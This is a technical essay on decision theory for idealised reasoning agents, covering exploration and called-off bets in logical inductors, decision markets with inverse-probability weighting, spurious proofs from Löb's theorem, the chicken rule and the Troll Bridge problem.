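Cohen and colleagues propose that a mentor do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes lets the mentor choose its actions for a while, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment where some mistakes were permanent, it did better than both its weak mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents. *Musings on Exploration* favours a similar approach, in which the agent asks a human to choose whenever it suspects a trap.

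This makes trials safer, but the agent is guaranteed only to match the mentor's performance. If the mentor also believes that the ten is worthless and never takes it, bets on the ten still lapse.

A commenter on the essay suggested that an agent could learn from the trials of simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ could simulate one of size 10⁹⁹⁹ choosing between the five and the ten, and see what happens. Each agent would then run only a small risk of disaster from exploring. The essay's author replied that the standard rule still requires infinitely many trials over all time, so learning from others would not reduce how much an agent explores. The suggestion also works best when the stronger agent can compute the payoff, as it can with the five and the ten. To simulate an agent pressing an unfamiliar button, it would already need to know what the button does.

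*Musings on Exploration* predicts that an agent that can rewrite its own program will delete its exploration rule, because exploring could be catastrophic. Another commenter doubted this, since the agent might recognise that without the rule it could no longer reason about actions it does not take.

### When a trial differs from a choice

Garrabrant considers traps the lesser problem. Even if every trial is harmless, an action taken because a trial is due may have different consequences from the same action taken because it looks best. For example, others may be able to predict a deliberate choice but not a trial.

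He illustrates this by changing the payoff to

U = (A + 100·P(A = 5)) / 1000,

where P(A = 5) is the market's probability that the agent takes the five. The agent still gets slightly more for taking the ten, but it gets far more if the market expects it to take the five. This is close to Newcomb's problem, except that the predictor knows only what the agent's own market knows. With ε = 0.01, the payoffs are as follows.

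| The agent's habit | P(A = 5) | Payoff of a five | Payoff of a ten | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fives, with tens as trials | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 | about 0.104 |
| Tens, with fives as trials | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 | about 0.011 |

Suppose the agent starts out taking fives. The market gives a five a probability of 99%, so when the agent tries a ten, it earns 0.109 instead of 0.104. Traders learn that tens pay more, and the agent switches to tens. As the market comes to give tens a high probability, both payoffs fall by almost 0.1. The agent still tries a five now and then, but it earns 0.006 from each five and 0.011 from each ten, so it doesn't switch back. A ten pays 0.005 more than a five in every round, yet the agent ends up earning about a tenth of what it earned at the start.

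No trader can profit by correcting the market here, because the conditional estimates of 0.006 and 0.011 accurately describe what a five and a ten pay on the days when this agent takes them. A designer would want to know what the agent would earn if it habitually took fives, but the payoff of a bet on one day's action does not depend on that. The agent is supposed to follow evidential decision theory, but exploration makes the act independent of the prediction, because the market's prices cannot reflect when a trial is coming. The agent therefore treats P(A = 5) as fixed, as causal decision theory would.

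The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Garrabrant considers an agent whose opponent is about equally powerful and tries to imitate it. Suppose both start by cooperating. The opponent cannot foresee a trial defection, so the agent gets 4 from it instead of 3 and learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too. After that, trying cooperation brings the agent 0 instead of 1, so it keeps defecting and gets 1 when it could have had 3.

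#### Where learning agents can settle

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) found the same difficulty outside logical induction, in ordinary learning programs. It studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates the reward of each action from experience and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. In the environments it studied, the reward can depend on both the action the program takes and the program's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it picks each action.

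They give the example of a driverless car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and the trial may well favour careful driving. Once many driverless cars are on the road and people know they rarely take risks, drivers may cut them off more often. Careful driving then takes longer than it did in the trial and loses some of its safety benefit.

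In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box. Taking one box pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so its expected reward is 10p. Taking both boxes pays 5 more in either case, so its expected reward is 5 + 10p. The expected reward of the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. Yet for every value of p, taking both boxes beats taking one by 5.

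Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate for all actions, that policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 5.

Their result is weaker for a program that doesn't keep trying every action. Its estimates need to be accurate only for actions it keeps taking, and it can settle on always taking one box. Suppose it believes taking both boxes is worth 3 and never tries it. The belief is false, because an agent that always takes one box would get 15 if it took both once. But this agent earns 10 every round, and forced exploration would correct its belief and reduce its reward to about 5. A false belief about an untaken action can therefore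 leave an agent better off than a true one would, at least when others respond to its policy.

Exploration does not always have this effect. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and dies if Death has predicted its choice. Picking each city half the time is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But a program that takes its favourite action in all but a small share of trials cannot settle on this policy, because it never mixes evenly. Bell and colleagues simulated a version where one city is somewhat safer, using a program that picks an action more often the higher its estimate is. The program reliably found the best mixture if they reduced its randomness slowly enough.

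### Trials that others can foresee

If unpredictable trials give the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem, the agent could make its trials predictable. *Predictable Exploration*, another post by Demski, considers this option. Under Garrabrant's modified payoff, if the market knows the agent will try the five today, P(A = 5) is close to 1 and the agent earns about 0.105, so the trial now shows what a predictable five is worth. On a day when the market is sure of a ten, the agent earns about 0.010.

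Demski sees two problems with this. First, if the market can predict the trials, it can also rule out the five on every other day, and an enforcing trader can then set the conditional estimate for the five on those days arbitrarily. The second problem arises in games. An agent that predictably cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma gives the other player a reason to defect, so it would probably learn to defect as well.

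For games, Demski suggests trying out whole policies instead of single actions. One such policy, which he calls NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the other player's probability of cooperating. If the other player can see that the agent is following this policy, that player has a reason to cooperate, and the agent would learn that the policy benefits it. Demski admits that some agents based on logical induction would defect against NicerBot anyway, and that a shrewd opponent might defect to teach the agent to adopt an even more generous policy.

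Judging whole policies gives the right answer in Newcomb's problem when the agent knows how policies affect rewards. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that rates each policy by the worst expected reward it considers possible. The agent took one box. But they had given it the problem's reward structure, so it did not need trials to learn what the policy of taking one box would earn.

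Demski proposes early exploration because the market can predict the trials. The agent decides using the market's prices from an earlier stage of its reasoning, when those prices did not yet predict whether a trial was coming. Conditional bets at that stage work as they do in Garrabrant's exploring agent. Other agents that reason for longer can work out what the early market will do, so they can predict the trial.

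However, the early market's prices reflect less information, so an agent that relies on them makes less informed choices. Demski therefore proposes two stages. The agent first uses the early market to choose a policy, a rule for responding to later prices, and then runs the market for longer and applies the rule. This leaves open how early the first stage should be. Prices from a very early market reflect almost no information and may lead to a bad choice of policy, while a late market may come after the point at which others predict the agent's behaviour. There are also far too many possible rules for the market to evaluate, and Demski has no principle for choosing a manageable set.

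*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* describes this loss of knowledge more precisely, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent. An agent that explores early and uses its early estimates takes only the opaque box, as it should. Suppose, for illustration, that taking both boxes brings a bonus of $3,000,000 on one day in ten, and that only the later market can predict which days. The early market values taking both boxes at about $301,000 and taking one at about $1,000,000, so the agent takes one box every day and misses every bonus. It cannot switch to the later market's estimates, because those already take into account whether a trial is coming and rule out some of the actions.

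The post is an attempt to combine the early market's lack of information about the agent's action with the later market's information about everything else. It uses ideas from differential privacy, the study of how to release useful information without revealing a particular secret, which here is what the agent will do. The author later added a note that the post has major flaws. The proof needs a different measure of information, and the designer has to choose carefully which facts the later market may pass on.

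## What decision markets show about called-off bets

Economists and computer scientists ran into the same problem when they tried to pay people for forecasts about decisions. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which a decision maker opens one conditional market for each option. Traders in each market forecast what would happen if she chose that option. When trading ends, she applies a decision rule, which turns the final prices into a choice. She pays the traders in the chosen option's market according to the outcome and refunds the bets in all the others.

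The enforcing trader in Garrabrant's example gains nothing by holding down the price of the ten, but a trader in a decision market can have a financial reason to post a false price for an option that nobody will try.

### Profiting from a worse choice

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a project manager who will hire one of two developers, A or B, and wants the one more likely to finish on time. The markets currently give A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. The last trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%.

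Her incentives depend on how the market pays. In the markets these researchers study, a trader replaces the current forecast with her own and receives the difference between the two forecasts' scores. One common rule gives a forecast p a score of 2p − p² if the developer finishes on time and −p² otherwise. If the trader believes that the true chance is q, her forecast has an expected score of

2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

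Her expected score is highest when p = q, so she does best by forecasting honestly. A scoring rule with this property is strictly proper. If she moves the forecast from p₀ to q, she expects to gain (p₀ − q)². If the manager pays $1,000 per point, correcting A's forecast from 60% to 70% is worth $1,000 × 0.1² = $10, but only if the manager hires A.

If the trader is honest, the manager hires B, refunds the bets on A and owes her nothing. If she also lowers B's forecast to 50%, the manager hires A and the trader expects $10. Her false forecast for B costs her nothing because the manager cancels that market. Hiring A instead of B lowers the project's chance of finishing on time from 80% to 70%.

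In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that if the decision maker always picks the option with the highest forecast, no scoring rule can guarantee that the last trader profits most by reporting honestly. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) repeats one of their examples, in which the market gets stuck at a wrong price. Two options have true chances of success of 80% and 75%, but the market forecasts are 80% and 30%. A trader who corrects the second forecast to 75% earns nothing, because the decision maker still picks the first option. She does better by raising it to 81%, because the decision maker then picks the second option and pays her for the improvement: 81% is slightly too high, but much closer to the truth than 30%. Later traders with the same beliefs have no reason to lower the forecast to 75%, since the decision maker would then cancel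 the bets on that option. A trader with slightly different beliefs, such as 79% and 74%, could still gain by changing at least one of the forecasts.

The problem is easier with a single adviser, for whom Othman and Sandholm found a scoring rule that removes any gain from steering the choice. The rule strictly rewards honesty only about the option the decision maker takes, a weaker standard that Chen and Kash call quasi-strict properness. The adviser can misreport the other options without lowering their score, provided the choice stays the same. Garrabrant's market has the same pattern, with an accurate price for the five and an arbitrary low one for the ten.

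### Why every option needs a positive chance

Chen and colleagues proved that a scoring rule can make honesty strictly the best policy for each forecast in a decision market if and only if the decision maker gives every option a positive chance of selection.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the manager has no chance of hiring A and will hire B. Two traders agree about B, but one gives A a 70% chance of finishing on time and the other gives it 20%. Their pay for any given forecast depends only on how B turns out, so they expect the same pay from it. The same forecast therefore maximizes expected pay for both traders, but it cannot match both traders' beliefs about A. No payment formula avoids this if the only outcome it uses is that of the option taken.

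The theorem covers traders who care about the profit from their current forecast. A trader who plans to return might still mislead the others and profit later by correcting them, as in ordinary forecasting markets. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that the condition is very slightly weaker for a single expert, and the decision maker can rule out some options after a few exceptional forecasts.

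Choosing at random does not keep traders honest unless the payments are also right. Chen and Kash consider a rule that picks each of two options with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success, together with a scoring rule that keeps a single expert honest. Suppose the market correctly gives one option an 80% chance of success and the other 70%. A trader who agrees with both figures still profits by changing them both to 75%. The change makes the worse option more likely to be chosen, which lowers the expected score of the forecast she replaced, and she is paid the difference between her forecast's score and that one's.

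#### Weighting by inverse probability

The remedy is to divide each score by the chance of the option that the decision maker took. Let d be the manager's chance of hiring A. Without weighting, the trader's correction to A's forecast has an expected value of d × $10, which she can increase by making the manager more likely to hire A. With weighting, it is

d × (1/d) × $10 = $10.

The chance of choosing A cancels out of the trader's expected payoff, and so does the chance of choosing B. Her expected total is the same as it would be from two ordinary forecasting markets that both settle, so she gains nothing by influencing the choice.

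Suppose the manager hires the developer with the higher forecast with 99% probability and the other with 1% probability. She multiplies the score for the less likely choice by 100 and the score for the more likely choice by about 1.01. Lowering B's forecast from 80% to 50% then costs the trader $1,000 × 0.3² = $90 on average, whichever developer the manager is likely to hire.

| Trader's forecasts | Expected pay if the manager always hires the favourite and refunds other bets | Expected pay with a 99% to 1% choice and weighting |
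|---|---|---|
| A 70%, B 80% (honest) | $0 | $10 |
| A 70%, B 50% | $10 | −$80 |

Chen and colleagues compare the manager to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being graded, and the assistant divides the graded question's marks by that chance, students have no reason to neglect questions that are unlikely to be graded. Monroe and Waggoner's *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) uses the same weighting for groups whose members both forecast and vote. The weighting keeps members from voting for whichever project would pay them most for their forecasts. It works because the voting procedure gives every project a positive chance of being chosen.

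The weighting equalises expected pay but raises the stakes. By moving A's forecast from 60% to 70%, the trader would ordinarily win $70 if A finishes on time and lose $130 if not. If A had only a 1% chance of being hired, those amounts would rise to $7,000 and $13,000, but the trader's expected gain would still be $10.

The decision maker's possible losses grow in the same way. Chen and colleagues show that they have no upper limit if she lets any option's chance get arbitrarily close to zero. If her budget is fixed, she must give each option a chance of at least the most she could owe on it before weighting, divided by the budget. For example, if she could owe $500 on each option and has $10,000, each option needs a chance of at least 5%. With two options, she can take the better one 95% of the time. With twenty, she has to give them all the same chance, and with more than twenty she can't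 afford the market at all.

Traders must also believe that the manager will abide by the draw. Chen and colleagues concede that this commitment is not credible, because a manager who knows which developer is faster will want to hire that one. Traders do not need to know the exact chances in advance, but if they expect her to ignore an unwelcome draw, they have the same reason to mislead her as before. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, still describe the use of such markets for real decisions as a hard problem.

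The practical damage from steering is less clear. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated programs that learned to forecast the contents of two urns. A decision maker then picked one urn and saw only its contents. With random choice and weighting, the programs quickly learned to report accurately. When the decision maker always picked the favourite, they learned to manipulate her, yet her decisions were often surprisingly good. A decision maker might therefore accept some steering to avoid deliberately taking bad options.

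### Reducing the cost of random choice

Some later designs keep the random choice but make its costs easier to manage. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) replace scores with shares that traders buy in advance. If the manager has a 1% chance of hiring A, a share in A's success pays $100 if she hires A and A finishes on time, and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks A has a 70% chance of finishing on time if hired values the share at 0.01 × 0.7 × $100 = 70 cents. If it costs 60 cents, the trader expects to make 10 cents.

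If the manager hires B, the bet is no longer called off and she loses her 60 cents. The rare large payout makes up for these frequent small losses. Her expected payoff is the same as under the scoring version, but the actual payoffs differ. Because traders pay in advance, they can never owe $13,000 after an unlucky draw. The market's operator can still owe large sums, and *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) proposes an insurance scheme that passes this risk to a third party.

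Proxy forecasting removes the need for random choice. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, have traders forecast a signal that the decision maker will see whatever she decides. Suppose a company is choosing between two products and its manager has test results for them. In the simulations, a product that would succeed gives a good result two-thirds of the time, and one that would fail gives a good result one-third of the time. A trader who gives a product a 60% chance of success should forecast a good result with probability

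(2/3 × 0.6) + (1/3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.53.

The manager pays for that forecast according to its accuracy even if she never launches the product, so she can choose the option that looks best. In the simulations, this worked about as well as a calculation that used everyone's information.

If the manager has no signal of her own, she can give one adviser a share of the profits in return for an honest signal, and have the others forecast that signal. Alternatively, she can pay two people for reporting signals that agree, and use their record on similar tasks to penalise them for agreeing blindly. Both versions fail if the people reporting signals collude with each other or with the forecasters.

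Proxy forecasting also requires evidence about an option that can be obtained without taking it, and knowledge of how that evidence relates to success. The simulated decision maker learned this relation from the outcomes of options she had chosen. An agent that has never taken the ten could learn it only if the ten resembles something the agent has tried. The agent would also have to base its choice on the market's forecast of the evidence. The enforcing trader could then influence the choice only through bets that settle, and would lose money on any that were wrong. If the agent kept using conditional bets on the ten, the enforcing trader could still influence the choice without betting on the evidence.

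### What carries over to logical inductors

The argument for the positive-chance condition also applies to logical inductors, because it does not depend on why traders trade. The argument about steering for profit applies only in part. A person who seeks expected profit may mislead a manager for a single gain of $10. The logical induction criterion permits any single gain, but a program that profited from steering the agent day after day would eventually exploit the market, which the criterion rules out. The enforcing trader only breaks even, so the criterion does not exclude it, though someone trading purely for money would have no reason to copy it.

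Decision markets also need less exploration than logical inductors. In a decision market, a one-in-a-million chance that an action is selected is enough to give a forecaster a reason to report honestly, provided that the decision maker multiplies the score by a million. In a logical inductor, a trader has to accumulate actual winnings. Suppose the agent tries the ten on day n with a chance of 1/n², so that it almost certainly makes only finitely many trials. Multiplying the stakes by n² would preserve a human forecaster's expected reward on each day. A trader in a logical inductor cannot keep enlarging its bets this way, because its possible losses must stay limited, and finitely many bets of limited size bring only a limited gain. If there are infinitely many trials, small bets of a fixed size are enough to correct a fixed false price without any weighting.

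### When settled bets mislead

Conditional bets can mislead a decision maker even when they settle regularly. Suppose the manager interviews A before each project and hires A only if the interview goes well. If hired for every project, A would finish half of them on time, but 80% of those that follow a good interview. Bets on A settle only after good interviews, so 80% is the correct price and no trader can profit by changing it. But the manager would be wrong to expect an 80% chance of finishing on time if she hired A after a bad interview.

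This error has a different cause from the false price of the ten, which survives because bets on the ten never settle. The price of A is accurate for the occasions when the manager chooses A, but those occasions are unusual. More projects of the same kind would only confirm the 80%. The error does not arise in Chen and colleagues' model because their decision maker has no private information and chooses using only the final forecasts and a random draw.

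Random choice can help with both problems, which makes them easy to confuse. If the manager sometimes hired A at random, regardless of the interview, bets limited to those occasions would settle at about 50%. But randomising does not help when the outcome depends on what others expect the agent to do, as in Garrabrant's variant of Newcomb's problem.

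## The view that proofs can settle the value of an untaken action

Trials and random choice correct a false price because someone takes the neglected action and bets on it settle. A proof could correct the price without anyone taking the action. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, the payoff rule alone implies that taking the ten would pay 1.

Eisenstat made this point in a comment on Garrabrant's post. He proposed two extra requirements for the logical inductor. Its prices must be propositionally consistent, meaning they obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not" every day, not just in the long run. It must also give probability 1 to every statement the deductive process has already proved.

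The original algorithm does not meet the first requirement. As *Counterfactual Induction* explains, the algorithm prices each sentence as a separate string of symbols, so two sentences that are equivalent by simple logic can have different prices until trading brings those prices together. Some later versions avoid this by assigning probabilities to whole worlds, each of which makes every sentence true or false.

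To see why the remedy works, let a again be the sentence that the agent takes the ten. Propositional consistency gives

P(a) = P(a and U = 1) + P(a and U ≠ 1).

Once "if a, then U = 1" has probability 1, the last term is zero. The other two prices are then equal, so their ratio, which is the agent's estimate for the ten, is 1, even if P(a) is one in a million. The enforcing trader can no longer hold one price at a tenth of the other, however much money it has. A similar proof fixes the estimate for the five at 0.5, so the agent takes the ten.

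Eisenstat did not think this solved the general problem, in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove an action's payoff and must generalise from experience. Suppose the payoff of the ten on day n is the output of a program that takes a year to run and has output 1 in every case anyone has checked. A trader may notice the pattern, but the deductive list contains no proof about today's payoff. Both "a and U = 1" and "a and U = 0" can then have positive prices, and the richest trader decides how P(a) divides between them. The same problem arises when payoffs depend on facts about the world, which arithmetic cannot prove.

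The remedy also requires P(a) to be above zero. If the inductor has proved that the agent will take the five, P(a) is zero and the estimate for the ten is 0/0 again. An agent that reasons about its own program can end up with such a proof.

### Proofs that make themselves true

Consider an agent that uses proofs alone, without a market. It knows its own program and the rule for its payoff, and it searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic of the following sentence, S:

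"If the agent takes the five, it gets 0.5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0."

The agent takes the five if it finds a proof of S, and otherwise takes the ten. This looks safe, because the ten is worth 1 and nobody would expect S to be provable.

However, a result that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that S does have one. According to Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "if provable, then true" only about sentences that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because we might expect a trustworthy system to prove it about every sentence.

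Löb's theorem applies to the agent as follows:

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. The agent then finds a proof of S and takes the five.
3. The five pays 0.5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of S is true as well, because its condition is false.
5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. Peano arithmetic can reproduce this reasoning, because it uses only the agent's program and the payoff rule.
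6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves S.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

This argument assumes that the agent finds any proof that exists. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length extends it to agents that give up after a long enough search.

Peano arithmetic has made no mistake here. S is true, but only because the agent acts on it. cousin_it and Vladimir Nesov (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, call such conclusions "silly" counterfactuals, and observe that a decision based on one can make it true by making its condition false. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which researchers developed for Newcomb's problem and similar cases.)

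*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the difficulty. It describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and takes whichever action the proof shows to be best. A malicious supplier can give this agent a valid proof in favour of a bad action. Like the enforcing trader, the supplier relies on a claim that nobody can refute while the agent acts on it.

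### The chicken rule

cousin_it and Nesov prevent these proofs by having the agent defy any proof about what it won't do. They assume a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. The agent can use it to learn whether a statement has a proof, by asking about a program that searches through all proofs and stops when it finds the right one. The agent then follows these steps:

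1. If the formal system proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that the system proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is the chicken rule, which cousin_it and Nesov describe as playing chicken with the universe. In the five-and-ten problem, the payoff rule provides a proof that the ten pays 1. If there were also a proof that the ten pays 0, the two together would prove that the agent does not take the ten. But the chicken rule would then make the agent take the ten, so the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only true statements, the second proof cannot exist, and the agent takes the ten.

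cousin_it and Nesov presented the argument for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs the agent's own program. The agent can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000, and the chicken rule excludes proofs of any other amounts. The agent therefore takes one box.

The chicken rule is the proof-based counterpart of Garrabrant's rule that the agent takes any action whose probability falls below ε, so *Musings on Exploration* treats it as an implicit form of exploration. It is much safer than ordinary exploration because the agent never has to act on the rule if its proof system is sound. A commenter on the essay adds that the agent cannot know that it never will, since it cannot prove that its own system is sound.

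In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen studies simple agents that search for proofs in a simple order and know that order. He shows that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee that these agents behave optimally.

#### Agents that need no such rule

cousin_it later argued, in another comment on Garrabrant's post, that agents with a halting oracle do not need the chicken rule. Such an agent can consider payoffs from the highest down and take the first action that provably leads to the payoff under consideration. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with a payoff of 1 and learns that the ten provably leads to it. It never gets as far as asking whether the ten leads to 0. A false proof that the five pays 1 would also do no harm, because it cannot exist: the agent would act on it, get 0.5, and thereby show that the system was unsound.

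cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, describes agents like these in modal logic, using a symbol for "it is provable that". Fallenstein pointed out that this makes it possible to compare them with other agents that act on proofs about one another.

cousin_it concluded that the trouble with untaken actions comes from approximating an ideal agent and not from the ideal itself. This is a fair point about the five and the ten, but real agents have to approximate. Without an oracle, an agent needs a limit on its search, and cousin_it and Nesov themselves complain that any such limit is an arbitrary number that has nothing to do with the decision. If the agent has no limit and stops at the first proof it finds for each action, it may come across a silly one first. Nor would an oracle for mathematics help with an action whose payoff depends on unknown facts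 about the world.

### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat also devised a problem in which proofs mislead an agent even when it searches for the best outcome first. The agent gets +10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10 instead.

In the proof version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Mathematicians have very little doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the agent could simply cross. Suppose it does so only if it can prove that crossing brings +10. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

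1. Suppose that C is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only after proving that crossing brings +10, so that statement is provable too.
3. Peano arithmetic can verify that the agent's search succeeded, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
4. It therefore proves that the agent gets both −10 and +10, which makes it inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
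6. Therefore, if C is provable, C is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the agent cannot also prove that crossing brings +10, so it stays. Eisenstat gives the formal argument for an equivalent problem, with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*.

Staying is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so the agent cannot prove that the bridge is safe. But this should leave the agent unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it is certain that the bridge would blow up.

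This certainty is a worse problem for an agent that weighs risks, which ought to cross if it thinks Peano arithmetic is very probably consistent. Suppose that the agent gives probability 1 to whatever is provable and uses the chicken rule for actions with probability zero, and that the troll blows up the bridge whenever this rule makes the agent cross. A similar argument then proves that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent refuses to cross even if an explosion would reduce its utility by only 0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would lead to one.

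#### A troll that punishes exploration

If the agent tried crossing now and then, it might learn that the bridge is safe. But a trial is also a reason for crossing other than that crossing is a good idea. In the version for exploring agents, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because a trial is due, or if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. On other days, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The argument now runs as follows:

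1. Suppose that the agent has proved C for today's round and that it crosses today.
2. Its beliefs respect its proofs, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
3. It is therefore not crossing because that looks best. Either a trial is due or Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. Therefore, if C is provable, C is true, and Löb's theorem makes C provable.

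An agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, but it stops once it finds this proof.

Troll Bridge makes Eisenstat's remedy for the five-and-ten problem look less attractive. The remedy gives probability 1 to whatever is proved, which prevents a rich trader from holding down the estimated value of taking the ten. In Troll Bridge, the same requirement overrules a rich trader who correctly expects crossing to yield +10.

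*Musings on Exploration* rejects the problem as unfair because the troll punishes the experiments an agent needs to learn about causes. It argues that one could design a similar troll for almost any method of exploring. For example, if an agent explores when it expects to gain enough information, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the expected gain is above some threshold. The author at first made an exception for Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true. After a commenter objected, the author conceded that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing was not the action the agent ranked highest.

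In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski agrees that punishing exploration is unfair to agents that learn without logical reasoning. But he thinks Troll Bridge reveals a worse problem with agents that reason logically, because they end up refusing to cross, no matter what they believed at the start. An ordinary learning program's success depends on its starting beliefs. If it starts with a high estimate for crossing, it will cross, get +10, and keep crossing.

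The ordinary program would fail every time too if the troll also punished any crossing not supported by a record of successful crossings. But no agent could build up such a record, so the failure would not show a flaw in the program. In the original Troll Bridge problem, the agent could cross safely.

#### Where the argument can be blocked

Several proposals accept Troll Bridge as a fair test but reject an inference in the argument. If an agent let its beliefs follow its proofs less strictly, it might find a proof of C without expecting exactly −10 from crossing. This would block the inference from what the agent has proved to what it expects. Demski objects that this exception is unprincipled. Bettors can win money from the gap between the agent's beliefs and its proofs, so closing the gap would improve the agent's beliefs but make it fail at the bridge again.

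Replacing "provable" with "has a probability of at least 0.95" blocks the use of Löb's theorem itself. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* attributes this observation to Eisenstat. The theorem relies on the fact that anything that follows from two provable statements is also provable. But if two statements each have a probability of 0.95, what follows from both is only guaranteed a probability of 0.90.

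Another option is to leave the agent's beliefs alone and have it value actions using a counterfactual expectation that need not agree with what it has proved. The agent could then be certain of C and still value crossing at +10, so a proof of C would no longer imply that it stays. Eisenstat originally presented Troll Bridge as an argument for this approach, which is a form of causal decision theory. Demski wants stricter limits on such expectations, but his proposal blocks the argument at the same step.

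Eisenstat also questions the step from "the agent crosses" to "the agent's search for a proof succeeded". He calls it causally backwards, because the search causes the action. In a causal model, one imagines a different action by cutting its links to its causes and changing only its effects. The agent would then suppose that it crosses and conclude nothing about its proofs, so the argument could not continue. But Eisenstat says researchers do not yet have a good equivalent of this operation for logic.

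Dropping trials and the chicken rule would remove the behavior that the troll punishes in the exploration version, but it would also bring back spurious proofs for the agents that need the rule. It would not help in the proof version, because the agent there uses neither.

### Valuing impossible suppositions by proof length

Spurious proofs often seem roundabout. A proof that the ten pays 1 needs only the payoff rule, whereas a proof that it pays 0 has to show that the agent won't take it. Garrabrant therefore conjectured informally that if the proof of "if X, then Y" is much shorter than any proof of "if X, then not Y", then Y really would happen if X were true.

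*Counterfactual Induction* builds a variant of logical induction on this idea. It argues that people do not answer what-if questions by dividing one probability by another. Someone who wonders how a shortage of Estonian lumber would affect the price of pencils imagines the shortage and thinks about pencils, without first estimating the probability that the shortage and a particular price occur together.

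The construction assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each sentence X under a supposition A, even if A contradicts the axioms. Its starting point is the ratio

(length of the shortest disproof of A and X together) / (length of the shortest disproof of A alone).

Let A be "the agent takes the ten". Suppose that the shortest refutation of A has to simulate the whole agent and is a million symbols long, while the payoff rule gives a 100-symbol refutation of "the agent takes the ten and gets 0". The ratio for "the payoff is 0" is then 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001. In a market that settled bets by these values, a bet on the ten would not lapse when the agent took the five, so the enforcing trader would lose money by betting that the ten pays nothing.

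The ratio cannot serve as the value itself. If X has nothing to do with A, neither X nor "not X" makes A any easier to refute, so both get a ratio of 1 and their values add up to 2. If A is consistent and X can't be refuted either, the ratio is infinity divided by infinity. The construction therefore uses the ratio only as an upper limit. It accepts any set of values that meets these conditions:

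- The value of X is no higher than the ratio.
- Sentences that are equivalent by simple logic, given A, have the same value.
- The values of X and "not X" add up to 1.
- A itself has a value of 1.
- The value of "X or Y" is no higher than the value of X plus the value of Y.

The last condition reflects how proofs work. Anyone who has disproved X and disproved Y can combine the two disproofs to disprove "X or Y".

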